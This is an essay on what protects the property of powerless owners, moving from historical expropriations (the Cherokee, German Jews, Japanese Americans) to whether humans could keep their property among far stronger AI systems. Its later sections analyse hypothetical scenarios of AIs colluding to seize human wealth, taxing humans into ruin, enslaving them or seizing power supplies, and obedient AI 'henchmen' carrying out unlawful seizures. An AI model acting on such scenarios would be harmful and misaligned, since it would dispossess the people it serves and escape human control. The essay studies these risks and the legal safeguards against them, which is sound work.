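Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, ask how people could punish the same acts without a government to organise them. In their model, two buyers deal repeatedly with one seller. A one-period boycott by both buyers is enough to deter the seller from cheating, but if only one boycotts, the seller still gains by cheating. The buyers cannot confer, and their private views of what counts as cheating differ. One may think a late delivery breaks the contract, while the other hardly minds.

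A public institution can solve this problem by classifying the seller's acts, even if it has no police. The institution can be a court or a single official, like the Law Speaker in medieval Iceland. Each buyer then knows which acts the other will punish. A buyer will join a boycott over a wrong done to the other if the public standard agrees with her own views often enough and she expects it to last. Hadfield and Weingast argue that law tends to be clear, stable, general and open to argument because those features let people predict whether it will serve them later.

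In a footnote, Hadfield and Weingast add that the standard has to protect only the people whose help is needed to enforce it. It could leave a third buyer unprotected if the other two can deter the seller without her. Almost every powerless owner, such as a nine-year-old heir, is in the third buyer's position.

Historical examples support that footnote. *The logic of commitment*, a book chapter on equality and the rule of law, notes that Athens gave equal legal rights to its poorest male citizens, whose arms and numbers helped hold officials to the law. Athens did not give these rights to women, slaves or resident foreigners, whom it did not need for this purpose. The chapter also describes the United States before the abolition of slavery as having "the rule of law for whites only".

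A clear public rule can even help one group keep another enslaved. The Takings Clause of the American constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) argues that the clause gave citizens a common signal for resisting such takings, and that the property it protected notably included slaves.

The group needed to enforce rights can change. If a king who depended on his nobles' soldiers builds a central army, the nobles can no longer restrain him alone. According to *The logic of commitment*, they may then offer merchants legal protection in return for support, or they may lose their own protection. The chapter predicts that legal protection will extend to more people over time because larger groups can withstand more of these shocks, though this may take a very long time.

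### Motives for protecting someone weaker

The law protects many people whose help the coalition enforcing it does not need, so some members of the coalition must have other reasons for protecting them. The table applies five possible motives to the case of a man with a severe brain injury who owns a house and will never work, vote or fight.

| Motive of the stronger party | Whom it protects | Does it protect this man? |
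|---|---|---|
| Expecting to be in that position later | People in a condition that anyone might share | Yes, since anyone can have an accident |
| Affection | People with strong friends or relatives | Only if he has some |
| Fear that the rule will weaken for all | Owners whose case resembles one's own | Yes, if others see his loss as a precedent |
| Wanting future trade or investment | People with something to offer | No, unless investors treat his loss as a warning |
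| Moral conviction | Anyone the conviction covers | Yes, if it covers him |

Only the wish for future trade clearly depends on the owner being useful. But if an owner who isn't useful also belongs to a group that stronger people can never join and rarely marry into, the first two motives mostly disappear too, and he has to rely on other people's consciences or their fear of a precedent.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive argues that fear of setting a precedent is a powerful deterrent to taking property, and extends the argument to AIs. One example is Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it and would win any war that followed. Guive thinks they refrain mainly because this would destroy trust in property everywhere. That is plausible for Alaska, since people in Wyoming or Vermont would wonder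 whether they were next. It is less clear what happens when the takers can draw a line that leaves most other owners feeling safe.

### The Cherokee

By 1830 the Cherokee had a written constitution, a newspaper and many farms like those of their white neighbours. Federal treaties guaranteed their land. Georgia wanted that land, where prospectors had found gold. It extended its own laws over the territory and barred Cherokee from testifying against white people in court. In 1832 it began distributing the land to white Georgians by lottery. John Ross, the principal chief, came home from Washington in 1835 to find that a lottery winner had taken his house.

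The Cherokee objected to Georgia applying its laws in their territory, and in 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that those laws had no force there. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. In 1835 a small Cherokee faction signed a treaty giving up about 7 million acres for $5 million and land further west. The Cherokee government rejected the treaty, but the US Senate approved it by one vote. In 1838 soldiers rounded up most of the roughly 16,000 people who remained and forced them west, and perhaps 4,000 died.

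Moral objections nearly prevented the removal of Native Americans from their land. Churches and women's groups in the North petitioned against it, and the Indian Removal Act passed the House of Representatives in 1830 by only 102 votes to 97.

White settlers gained the farms and the gold, and their own property remained secure. The precedent spread mainly to other Native nations. Guive argues that removal was a mistake because it made other tribes distrust American offers, which worsened later wars. He gives no evidence for this, and even if he is right, most of the harm fell on people other than the Georgians who got the land.

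In 1906 the Supreme Court upheld an award that gave the Cherokee about $1.1 million, plus interest since 1838, but did not return their land. The award was largely for removal costs that the government had wrongly charged them.

### Jewish property in Germany

About half a million Jews lived in Germany in 1933, less than 1% of the population. Boycotts and threats pushed many to sell their businesses cheaply. In 1938 the government made Jews register their assets. After the pogrom that November it fined them a billion marks, which it collected by taking a fifth, and later a quarter, of their registered wealth. Emigrants also paid a 25% flight tax, and by 1939 they lost 96% of any money they exchanged for foreign currency. From November 1941 the state automatically took the property of Jews it deported abroad.

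The state gained most, but business rivals, banks and ordinary households gained too. The historian Frank Bajohr estimated that at least 100,000 people in and around Hamburg bought goods that had belonged to Jews.

Most other Germans kept their houses and firms. The exceptions were mainly the regime's opponents. The Nazis seized the trade unions' assets in 1933 and confiscated the fortune of Fritz Thyssen, an industrialist who had helped to finance them, after he broke with them in 1939. Savers also lost heavily, because the government had used their deposits to pay for the war, and the currency reform of 1948 left them with 6.5 new marks for every 100 old ones. Their losses came from the war, and probably not from a general decline in respect for property after the attack on Jewish owners.

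Affection seems to have protected some Jews in Nazi Germany. The regime spared many who were married to non-Jews from the harshest measures. In early 1943 the police held about 2,000 Jews, mostly men with non-Jewish wives, in a building on Rosenstrasse in Berlin. The wives protested outside for days, and the police released nearly all the men. Historians disagree about whether the protest caused the releases or the police had never planned to deport the men.

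Restitution began only after foreign armies had defeated the Nazi regime. In 1947 the American occupation authorities ordered the return of identifiable property, and a West German law of 1957 provided compensation for much of the seized property that could not be returned. Jewish organisations claimed property whose owners had died without heirs. Most claims in East Germany had to wait until reunification in 1990.

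### Japanese Americans

In February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt authorised the army to exclude people from military areas. The army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, two-thirds of them American citizens, from the West Coast and confined them in camps.

Japanese Americans sent to internment camps during the Second World War usually kept legal title to their property, but families often had only about a week to sell or store it. From the camps they could not run a farm, keep up a mortgage or guard a warehouse. Neighbours and dealers bought their trucks, shops and crops for very little, and a leader of the vegetable growers in Salinas admitted that his members wanted to get rid of the competition. A federal commission later estimated that the internees lost between $149 million and $370 million in property and income, in 1945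 dollars. Other Americans' property rights did not noticeably suffer.

In Hawaii, by comparison, people of Japanese ancestry made up more than a third of the population, and the economy depended on their work. Although Japan had attacked Hawaii itself, the authorities there interned fewer than 2,000 of these roughly 158,000 people. Their importance to the economy probably protected many of the rest, though a shortage of ships also made mass removal difficult.

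A few people acted from conviction. Bob Fletcher, a state agricultural inspector in California, quit his job to run the farms of three interned families. He paid their taxes and mortgages, kept only half the profits, and returned the farms after the war.

California barred Japanese immigrants from owning farmland, so Kajiro Oyama bought land in the name of his six-year-old son Fred, an American citizen. In 1944, while the family was still excluded from the West Coast, the state sued to take the land. The US Supreme Court ruled for Fred in 1948.

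In 1948 Congress passed a law under which the government eventually paid Japanese Americans about $37 million on claims of $148 million. In 1988 it granted $20,000 to each surviving internee, about 82,000 people. By then Japanese Americans had representatives in both houses of Congress, including two senators from Hawaii, who helped pass the law.

Fear of a precedent did little to protect the property of the Cherokee, the German Jews or the Japanese Americans. Most other owners thought that q was close to zero, and they were largely right. Ancestry also determined who was at risk in Oklahoma, where guardians could take the property of the Osage while white Oklahomans' property stayed safe. Because protection failed in all these cases, they cannot show how often fear of a precedent prevents expropriation.

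### Married women gain protection

Under English common law, which most American states had adopted, a husband took ownership of his wife's money and goods when they married, and he controlled her land. Rich fathers could avoid this by leaving property to trustees for a daughter, but most families had no such trust.

Legislatures expanded married women's property rights before women could vote for legislators. Mississippi passed a limited law in 1839. New York protected wives' property in 1848 and their wages in 1860. England let wives keep their earnings in 1870 and gave them control of nearly all their property in 1882.

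Debt seems to explain some of the early American laws that let married women own property. After the financial panic of 1837, if a father had given his daughter $1,000, her husband's bank could take it for his debts. A law that made the money hers kept it in the family, so men had a selfish reason to support it.

Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt argue in *Women's Liberation* (2009) that a man gained from power over his own wife but lost from the power other men had over his daughters. As education became more valuable, they argue, fathers cared more about their daughters' position and about mothers' ability to invest in children, until men as a group preferred reform.

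Women also campaigned for the reforms. Ernestine Rose began collecting signatures in New York in 1836, and about 26,000 people signed petitions in England in 1856. New York's reforms fit fathers' interests fairly well, since the state protected married women's inheritances before their wages. England's 1870 law fit them less well because it did most for poor working wives, whose husbands had been able to take their pay. The campaigners' moral argument probably mattered more there.

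Married women gained property rights without force or a vote, so an enforcing coalition can protect people whose help it does not need. But these women had fathers, brothers and sons in the coalition, and their work was valuable. The law recognized neither advantage for enslaved women in Mississippi. The state's 1839 act dealt mostly with slaves and protected a wife's ownership of them.

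## Whether the comparison with retirees and children fits humans among AIs

Humans in an economy run by AI systems might have no relatives in the group that holds power, whereas most retirees today have children who work, and a married woman in 1840 had a father or a brother among the men who made the laws. Several writers nevertheless think that people could live in such an economy as retirees do now, on income from property they cannot defend.

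The economist Robin Hanson made the comparison in 2009 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Two dozen experts at a workshop had mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, but Hanson thought law mattered more. He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want a place that valued their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. Few would look for a nation of weak and stupid people, or check a survey of the inhabitants' values. Someone choosing where to retire cares less about whether her skills are valued and mainly needs the locals to respect her property.

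Hanson expects humans to be in the position of retirees once robots are vastly more capable. If robots deal with humans under the same law they use among themselves, human savings should buy a comfortable place in a very rich world, but it is very uncertain whether they will. A woman who retires to Portugal can find out beforehand how it treats foreign pensioners, and she can leave if the treatment gets worse. Humans can't do either with a robot society because it doesn't exist yet.

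Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) explains why working "ems", software copies of human brains, might leave idle humans alone. He writes that people today do not kill retirees and take their property partly because this would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on, and partly because they have social ties to retirees. Ems will not expect to become human, but they will have retirees of their own, who are vulnerable in similar ways.

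In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says a long-lived em might have a useful career of perhaps a subjective century. At a typical 1,000 times human speed, that career would last about five calendar weeks, so the em would have good reason to think about retirement. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), called Hanson's argument much weaker than it looks. It is weaker still for AIs that, unlike ems, are not copies of people, because they would not share the ems' human memories and friendships.

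Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote *Life after work*, argued in 2025 that humans could live off savings, investments and government payments even if AIs were collectively far stronger. Any one person is already helpless against the rest of society, yet few people live in fear of it, because the law protects them. This shows that people can be weak and still keep their property. But most members of society resemble the typical person, so they rarely unite against him. A rule that let them rob him would endanger them too, whereas AIs could write a rule that endangered only humans.

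Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, compares AIs to working taxpayers. By his estimate, Americans on six-figure salaries pay roughly 20% of their income to old people, including millionaires they would never choose to help. They pay because it is easier than becoming outlaws or moving abroad, though they might do either if the rate were 99%. This explains why workers obey the tax law, but the law exists in large part because retirees vote. The comparison therefore requires humans to keep their influence over a state that no longer needs their work. A commenter on Patel's essay thought that groups had rarely or never kept their political power after losing all their economic power.

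### Why working AIs might protect idle owners

Guive Assadi, who used Alaska as an example in his argument about precedent, relies less on the goodwill of the strong. He would give AIs the right to earn wages and own property, so that they would have something to lose if property became insecure. He thinks this could protect humans even if they did no useful work.

AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview by Daniel Filan, describes a scenario with three kinds of AI, A, B and C, in order of increasing capability. Suppose somebody proposes taking the humans' property. The A AIs still do useful work, but they can see that better models will eventually replace them. They will then be idle owners living off their savings, like the humans, so they have a reason to oppose a rule that lets workers take idle owners' property.

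Some invented arithmetic shows how strong this fear would have to be. Suppose humans own a fraction h of all wealth, and the AIs divide it among themselves in proportion to what each already has. Every AI's wealth is then multiplied by 1/(1 − h). Let p be the extra chance that, because of the precedent, an AI later loses everything. On average it ends up with

(1 − p)/(1 − h)

times its original wealth, so taking the humans' property pays whenever p is smaller than h.

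If humans own 80% of everything, the fear of being next deters AIs only if they put p, the chance of being next, above 80%. If humans own 2%, a p of just over 2% is enough. This fear protects humans best once they are relatively poor. It protects them least at the start, when they own nearly everything, so they would then have to rely on their own work and their control of the police and army. AIs that dislike risk, or that expect taking the property to be damaging in itself, would hold back at a lower p.

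Assadi expects confiscating property to do great economic damage. After the Bolsheviks confiscated most Russian land and factories, he notes, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. A civil war caused some of that collapse. The Bolsheviks also took property and crops from producers, who then had less reason to produce. Confiscating property from people who produce nothing would reduce output only if it made producers afraid of losing theirs too.

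Assadi says he doesn't want to rely too much on the comparison with human retirees, because people have special norms about the old. He suggests that AIs might want to retire too, but calls this speculative. As Filan points out, a company building an AI to work would prefer one that doesn't want to stop.

Some AIs might never become obsolete. Filan imagines a group of them doing 60% of all work, while weaker AIs do the other 40%. Assadi thinks the top group might spare the humans, because the weaker AIs could otherwise strike or demand higher wages. Filan replies that the top AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers, which no human conqueror can do. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck those computers first, and that simple jobs may always suit small models. They leave open how easily the stronger AIs could protect the hardware.

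### Whether AIs would see themselves in humans

Filan doubts that the A AIs would identify with humans. They could support a rule that protects everyone who does useful work and nobody else. Assadi answers that they will need protection themselves one day. This assumes that a replaced AI remains a separate owner with its own savings. If engineers keep upgrading it, or if it passes its wealth to a successor with the same goals, it has much less to fear. Assadi asks why humans could not have upgrades too. Filan thinks AIs would be easier to upgrade, since designers can build them for it.

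One critic of the retirement comparison gives three reasons why the young do not kill the old and share out their property. The young hope to retire themselves, they care about their parents, and they would find it hard to organise against old people's accumulated power. The critic thinks that only the third reason might apply to AIs, and not for long, because much cleverer systems would soon learn to coordinate. The critic may dismiss the first reason too quickly, since obsolescence could affect an AI much as old age affects a worker. But that reason would apply only if AIs expected their own fate to be tied to that of humans.

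The critic adds that AIs could, without seizing anything, vote for property taxes so high that people living off property could not survive. Suppose a human and an AI each own assets of 200,000 that earn 5% a year, and the AI also earns 100,000 from work. A 5% annual tax on assets takes the human's entire income of 10,000, but only 9% of the AI's. Because the same rate applies to both, the tax alarms nobody who expects to keep working. AIs that planned to live off their savings would oppose it, much as workers in their fifties oppose a pension cut.

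The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In its online supplement, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* argues that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting anyone else's. Similarly, someone who sees a farmer take a hen's eggs does not conclude that the farmer would steal from his neighbours. Two AIs might also be able to make deals by inspecting each other's minds or jointly building a third AI they both trust, but humans would not be skilled enough to take part.

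Assadi anticipates some of this. He points out that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one party could hide a flaw in a jointly built enforcer. He thinks people don't trade with ants because ants cannot understand an offer, whereas humans could understand one from an AI. He also notes that Amazon does not take the property of a man selling ice cream on a beach, though it is far more sophisticated than he is. But the ice cream seller can call on police and courts that Amazon does not control, so the example is weak evidence about a world in which AIs control the police and courts.

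In the interview, Filan argued that many animals understand not wanting to be killed, and people eat them anyway. Assadi replied that animals do not reciprocate, and that most people have never considered that stronger minds might one day treat them the way they treat animals. Filan observed that most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarians, though they have presumably considered this possibility. This is casual evidence, but it counts against the idea that fear of setting a precedent restrains people from harming other species.

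Others ask how law could bind superintelligent systems at all, since chimpanzees could not have kept humans out of their forests by passing a law. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AIs with property rights would value a shared legal order for their own reasons, because it would protect them from one another. The abstract of a University of Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), gives a reason to doubt this. People need law partly because they are biased, can process only so much information and struggle to coordinate in large numbers, so agents without these limits have less reason to value it. Even if AIs do want law, they could write one that leaves humans out, just as Hadfield and Weingast's two buyers could deter a seller from cheating them without protecting a third buyer.

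Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5% to 10% if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy. It would depend on nobody else, so it would have no reason to worry about setting a precedent.

### What protects each kind of owner

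Of the three kinds of owner, retirees come closest to Assadi's argument. In the earlier example, workers helped block a pension cut only while they thought the pension had a reasonable chance of lasting until they retired. AIs would likewise have to believe that the rule protecting idle owners would last until they needed it. Rapid progress might help, because an AI that expects to be obsolete next year has more reason to care about that rule than a 25-year-old worker has to care about a pension. But retirees also have votes and families, which humans among AIs might lack.

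This kind of self-interest doesn't protect a nine-year-old heir, since no adult will ever be a child again. She is protected by affection and by the prospect of growing up, because a trustee who robs her knows that in nine years she can read the accounts and sue him. Humans would become weaker relative to AIs every year, so affection is the only one of these two protections they could have.

Assadi thinks AIs probably will love humans somewhat as people love dogs, at least at first, and gives Anthropic's Claude as an example. Filan replied that one company's model is weak evidence about the others, and Assadi does not base his argument on affection. The family comparison may work better in reverse, with humans as ageing parents and AIs as their grown children. Hanson noted in 2009 that adults try to raise children to be law-abiding, and that similar reasoning applies to robots. Some grown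 children protect their parents' savings and others steal them, so, as with the widow's son and daughter, it would help to have several AIs willing to check on one another.

A small shareholder is safer because large pension funds own the same kind of share, and a company that pays them a dividend has to pay him too. He does not need others to love him, as children do, or to expect to end up like him, as retirees do. If AIs invested their savings in the same companies as humans, a manager who looted one of those companies would also be stealing from the AIs, and the AIs would be much better than humans at noticing.

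The comparison with minority shareholders seems the most promising of the three, but it works only while the rules treat all shareholders alike. A controlling family can already get around the rule that every share receives the same dividend by having the company overpay a supplier the family owns, and AIs in control of a legislature could tax only human shareholders. Minority shareholders' other defences would protect humans less. Selling their shares does not help if AIs run every company they could buy into, and a controlling owner who no longer needs human savings has less reason to keep human investors happy.

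### A superintelligence that wants zinc

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks when an AI that gives no weight to human welfare would still refrain from taking everything. In the model, the AI's goal is to make something like paperclips, and it needs zinc, which humans own and produce. Thompson weakens the humans' position in each successive version of the model.

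| Situation | When the AI holds back | What it then does | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans can punish it | Punishing costs them less than the theft | Buys the zinc | It steals |
| Humans cannot punish it but can move production to a rival AI | It is patient | Takes part of the zinc every year | It takes everything, and production moves away |
| Humans are trapped under one AI | It is patient | Taxes them every year | It takes everything, and production falls |
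| The AI deals with humans only once | Humans produce little until it pays, and it is patient | Pays in advance | It ignores them, and they live at subsistence level |

In the second and third situations, the AI holds back if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose an AI can either take everything this year, getting S now and s in each later year, or take only part and get T every year. The discount factor δ measures how much it values next year's income compared with this year's. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI takes only part when δ is at least 0.67. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

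In the second and third situations the humans avoid ruin, but the AI still expropriates them by taking 40 a year and paying nothing. Thompson even describes a case in which the AI enslaves humans and looks after them because healthy slaves produce more.

The restraint also depends on humans producing something. Suppose machines run the zinc mine and humans only own it. An AI that takes the mine gets 100 this year and 100 in every later year, so s equals S. The left side of the condition is then zero and the right side is 60, so the AI takes the mine however patient it is. Humans produce nothing, so they can't threaten to withhold output. Only the first situation could still protect them, but it requires the power to punish, which powerless owners lack.

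Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. Such an AI would have little reason to steal from them, but it might harm them through pollution. Humans might be able to pay it to stop, but they would need to have something the AI values and would rather earn than take. The model is therefore little reassurance to idle humans who own land or power stations that an AI could use.

Some of Assadi's historical examples have a similar limitation, because the conquered people had something to offer their conquerors. The Mongols planned to turn conquered Chinese farmland into pasture, he says, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the farmers instead. The Spanish made Aztec royals into nobles because this made Mexico easier to rule. Assadi's closest case to total expropriation is Tasmania, where he stresses the enormous technological gap and the lack of a shared legal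 system. But in Tasmania the British settlers also wanted the land for sheep and had little use for the islanders' labour.

### Trade with humans who still work

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) also propose property rights for AIs, along with the rights to make contracts and to sue for harm. Unlike Assadi, they rely on continuing trade between humans and AIs. In their model, a side that attacks while the other cooperates gains 5,000, and each side gains 3 from every trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than it would have from a successful attack. But if humans run out of things to sell after 500 trades, each side has gained only 1,500. Even with continuing trade, each side does best to attack if it expects the other to attack.

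Humans could sell land and other resources for a while, but Salib and Goldstein say this protects them only until those resources are sold. After that, the safety argument holds only if human labour is still valuable to AIs. They think it could be, even if AIs become better at every task. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour would lose $500 of billing by doing them, so she is better off paying an accountant $300. An AI might similarly hire humans to maintain its servers so that it can use its own resources for more valuable work.

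Whether an AI would hire humans depends on which resource is scarce. AIs can copy themselves, so they are more likely to run short of computer chips or energy than of time. Humans do not need specialised chips to live, so an AI short of chips could gain by employing humans. But humans do need energy, so an AI short of energy would rather do the work itself. Salib and Goldstein say it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. People living as retirees would be even worse off, since they would use energy without offering any work in return.

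## Which protections depend on human enforcers

Even if AIs agreed to respect human property, somebody would have to enforce the agreement. People currently enforce such agreements, for very different reasons.

### The people behind each step

The table shows who usually acts for each kind of owner, with the main motive in brackets.

| Owner | Notices | Complains | Decides | Compels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
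| Child with a private trust | Parent (affection) | Parent or adult co-beneficiary (affection, own share) | Judge (professional duty) | Court officers, bank staff (wages) |
| Foster child whose benefits the state takes | Social worker or journalist, by chance (conscience, a good story) | Lawyer (conviction) | Judge (professional duty) | Agency officials (court orders, bad publicity) |
| Widow with a guardian | Court auditor (salary), daughter (affection, inheritance) | The same people | Judge (professional duty) | Police (wages), bonding company (contract) |
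| Small shareholder | Fund managers, lawyers (profit) | Lawyer (a cut of the money) | Judge (professional duty) | Court officers, company staff (wages) |
| Pensioner facing a cut | Pensioner (own income) | Pensioners' groups, older workers (own pensions) | Legislators (re-election) | Officials who send the payments (wages) |
| Old endowment | Staff, local residents (jobs, loyalty) | Attorney general (votes) | Judge (professional duty) | Court officers (wages) |

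Software could already do much of the checking, such as comparing a guardian's accounts with bank statements. For now, only people can issue a binding judgment or order an eviction.

Most people in the last two columns have never met the owner. A bailiff who doesn't care about a girl will still remove her uncle from her house, because that is his job. This helps unloved owners, but it also makes their protection depend heavily on who employs the bailiff or, if a machine replaces him, on whose instructions it follows.

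### Cheap monitoring and legal help

AI that works under human direction could help weak owners most with noticing losses and complaining about them. If a complaint costs $5,000 to prepare and succeeds 60% of the time, it is worth making only for losses above $8,333. If AI cuts the cost to $200, the threshold falls to $333. The wards of the Alaskan guardianship company, who probably lost less than $6,000 each on average, would then have had claims worth bringing.

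An AI could also have compared the prices the Minnesota trust company charged for its bonds with market prices. It might have exposed the markup, which lasted more than twenty years, in the first year.

In the earlier example, a taker gained 100 if he escaped and lost 100 if the enforcement chain succeeded. If noticing and complaining each work 50% of the time, and deciding and compelling each work 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 20% of the time and the taker expects to gain about 60. If noticing and complaining each work 95% of the time instead, the chain succeeds about 73% of the time and he expects to lose about 46.

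AI's legal ability has improved quickly. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. They also describe a study in which language models judging carelessness, much like human jurors, gave more weight to whether a precaution was common than to what it would cost. These results suggest that an AI could draft the widow's complaint, but an exam doesn't test whether it would spot a forged cheque.

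An adviser must also serve the owner's interests. Participants at the Cambridge workshop of more than forty scholars overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet the usual conditions for fiduciary duties. If courts accepted this, the girl's AI adviser, or the company providing it, would have to put her interests first.

The same tools also help those who take property, such as the companies that states hire to find foster children's benefits. An AI monitor would have to report to someone outside the state agency, because reports sent only to the agency would be as useless to the child as the official notices were in Alaska.

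Complaints that are easy to file could also overwhelm the courts. If a court can hear 1,000 cases a year and receives 10,000, most owners will wait years unless the state hires more judges or lets AI decide some cases.

### Officials who need no staff

A government that replaces its clerks and police with obedient machines no longer has to worry that its staff will refuse an order. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to whoever directs them but have no commitment to the law. Unlike a human official, an AI henchman cannot go to prison for breaking the law, so its main reason to obey it is to keep its boss out of trouble.

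Suppose an unlawful seizure needs 20 officials, each with a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that they all obey is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Twenty copies of one AI model would probably all make the same choice. If that model has a 5% chance of refusing, the seizure goes ahead 95% of the time.

Victims may also lose the right to sue. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues imagine a prisoner who will lose his sight without a daily medicine. To punish him, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the supply. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI warden does the same, he has nobody to sue, because the AI is not a legal person, the medical staff were deceived, and the state in this example is immune. A ward might likewise have nobody to sue if an AI ran a public guardian's office and misused her money.

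Human officials are not always a good safeguard. Some employees of a California public guardian stole from the people in their care, whereas an AI would have had no personal use for the money. Officials have also carried out seizures rather than refusing, as when soldiers rounded up the Cherokee and German officials collected the levy on Jewish wealth. Refusal probably protects people best when officials see them as their own kind; for example, a policeman might refuse to evict pensioners who remind him of his parents.

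Replacing officials with AI would probably reduce petty theft by subordinates but make large seizures by their superiors easier. The second effect seems more dangerous, because a court can still punish a clerk who steals.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that any AI agents governments use in high-stakes work, such as policing and running prisons, should be designed to refuse illegal orders. The law would place duties on the agents themselves, and they could hold certain government roles only if they demonstrably followed the law. Because current models can read ordinary legal text, an agent could look up the law, reason about it and consult a lawyer in hard cases. Many earlier writers assumed programmers would have to translate statutes into code.

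Identical copies tend to act alike, which would then help owners. If a model refused 95% of unlawful seizures, only 5% would go ahead, compared with 36% under the 20 human officials.

If the design worked, it would prevent many of the thefts by guardians and trustees, since the agent would not forge a signature or file false accounts. But it would allow many of the largest losses, because they were legal. The US Supreme Court let states spend foster children's benefits on their care, and parliaments in Argentina and Hungary passed laws to take over pension accounts. Law-following agents might have refused to apply Georgia's laws to Cherokee land, but they would probably have removed the Cherokee, because the Senate had approved a treaty.

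Refusing to take part in a theft is also different from reporting one. If a son took money from his mother's account, an AI bookkeeper might refuse to hide the withdrawals but still not report them unless the law or its designers required it to.

AI agents that follow the law must interpret it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues ask whether they should go by a law's text or its purpose. In the German mortgage case of 1923, an agent that read the currency laws literally would have let the landowner repay in nearly worthless marks, while one that put good faith first would have protected the lender. Human judges disagreed about this, and the supreme court could correct the lower courts. Whoever decides how an AI interprets the law would settle thousands of such cases at once.

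Workshop participants raised several other objections:

- People often resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. A human clerk might excuse a confused widow who files a form late, whereas a strict agent would not.
- A fair trial of an AI might require giving it some rights, such as a lawyer and an appeal. The original proposal gave it only duties.
- Blaming the AI could distract attention from the company that built it.

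Existing law may also fit AI badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that large numbers of agents could learn to get around the rules against market manipulation, which lawmakers wrote with humans in mind. Many laws depend on what a person intended, and intent is hard to establish for an AI. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt by itself.

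The biggest difficulty is that developers do not yet know how to make an AI reliably do what anyone intends, including obey the law. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a system that depends less on designing AIs well. AIs would run "A-corps", human-owned companies that hold money and computing power in their own name. An action would count as a company's only if it carried that company's digital certificate, so a court could tell which company had caused harm even if its AIs had copied themselves or vanished. The company would pay damages and have less left for its AIs' own goals, which would give the AIs a reason to obey the law even if they did not care about it.

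This would make it easier to find and punish whoever takes property, but only while courts could seize an A-corp's assets. It would also leave the human owner in the position of a small shareholder, whose company's managers know far more about it than she does and could divert its money to their own projects.

### When a state no longer needs its citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose control of the state without an AI coup. The paper says governments serve citizens partly because of elections, but also because they need people's taxes, labour and cooperation. AI could weaken this dependence.

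If AIs produce most of the wealth, governments can fund themselves by taxing AI profits. If machines staff the police and army, a government has less to fear from mutiny, protest or revolution. If AIs draft and interpret the laws, people may no longer understand the rules well enough to use them. Governments would still have strong reasons to automate, since a country that kept relying on humans could fall behind its rivals.

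Drago and Laine (2025) reason similarly about property in *The Intelligence Curse*, listing courts that protect it among the things governments provide to make citizens more productive, and therefore more taxable. A state that gets its money from AI gains less from such courts. They compare such a state to countries that live off oil, though AI, unlike oil, does not run out.

A ruler who doesn't need taxpayers may still look after them, but the record of resource-rich countries is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 per person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

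Drago and Laine cite research that attributes such generosity to rulers' fear of revolt, and they expect AI surveillance and drones to remove that fear. They find more hope in Norway, which was a stable democracy with honest officials before it discovered oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. A study they cite found that most states became less democratic after finding oil, but those already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' money. But oil states still need people as soldiers and clerks, so even Norway is not a full test of the theory.

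Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state supports people who can no longer earn, they come to depend on the state just when it stops depending on them. A worker who loses her savings can live on her wages, but an owner without wages who loses her savings may have nothing else to live on.

### Replies to the argument

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that humans as a whole would lose power if AI did what people wanted. If AIs cannot own anything, all the income from their work goes to the humans who own them. If they earn wages, competition from new copies may push wages down to roughly what it costs to run an AI, and governments could tax any surplus at more than 50%. Humans could also have AI advisers that invest for them, represent their political interests and warn them of any loss of human control.

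Davidson thinks such an outcome is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also expects the problem to develop slowly enough for people to respond.

This is a good reply to the claim that all humans would lose power, but it is much less reassuring for the widow. Davidson accepts that a state has less reason to serve citizens whose labour it no longer needs. Company owners and officials might then be secure while small savers depended on their goodwill.

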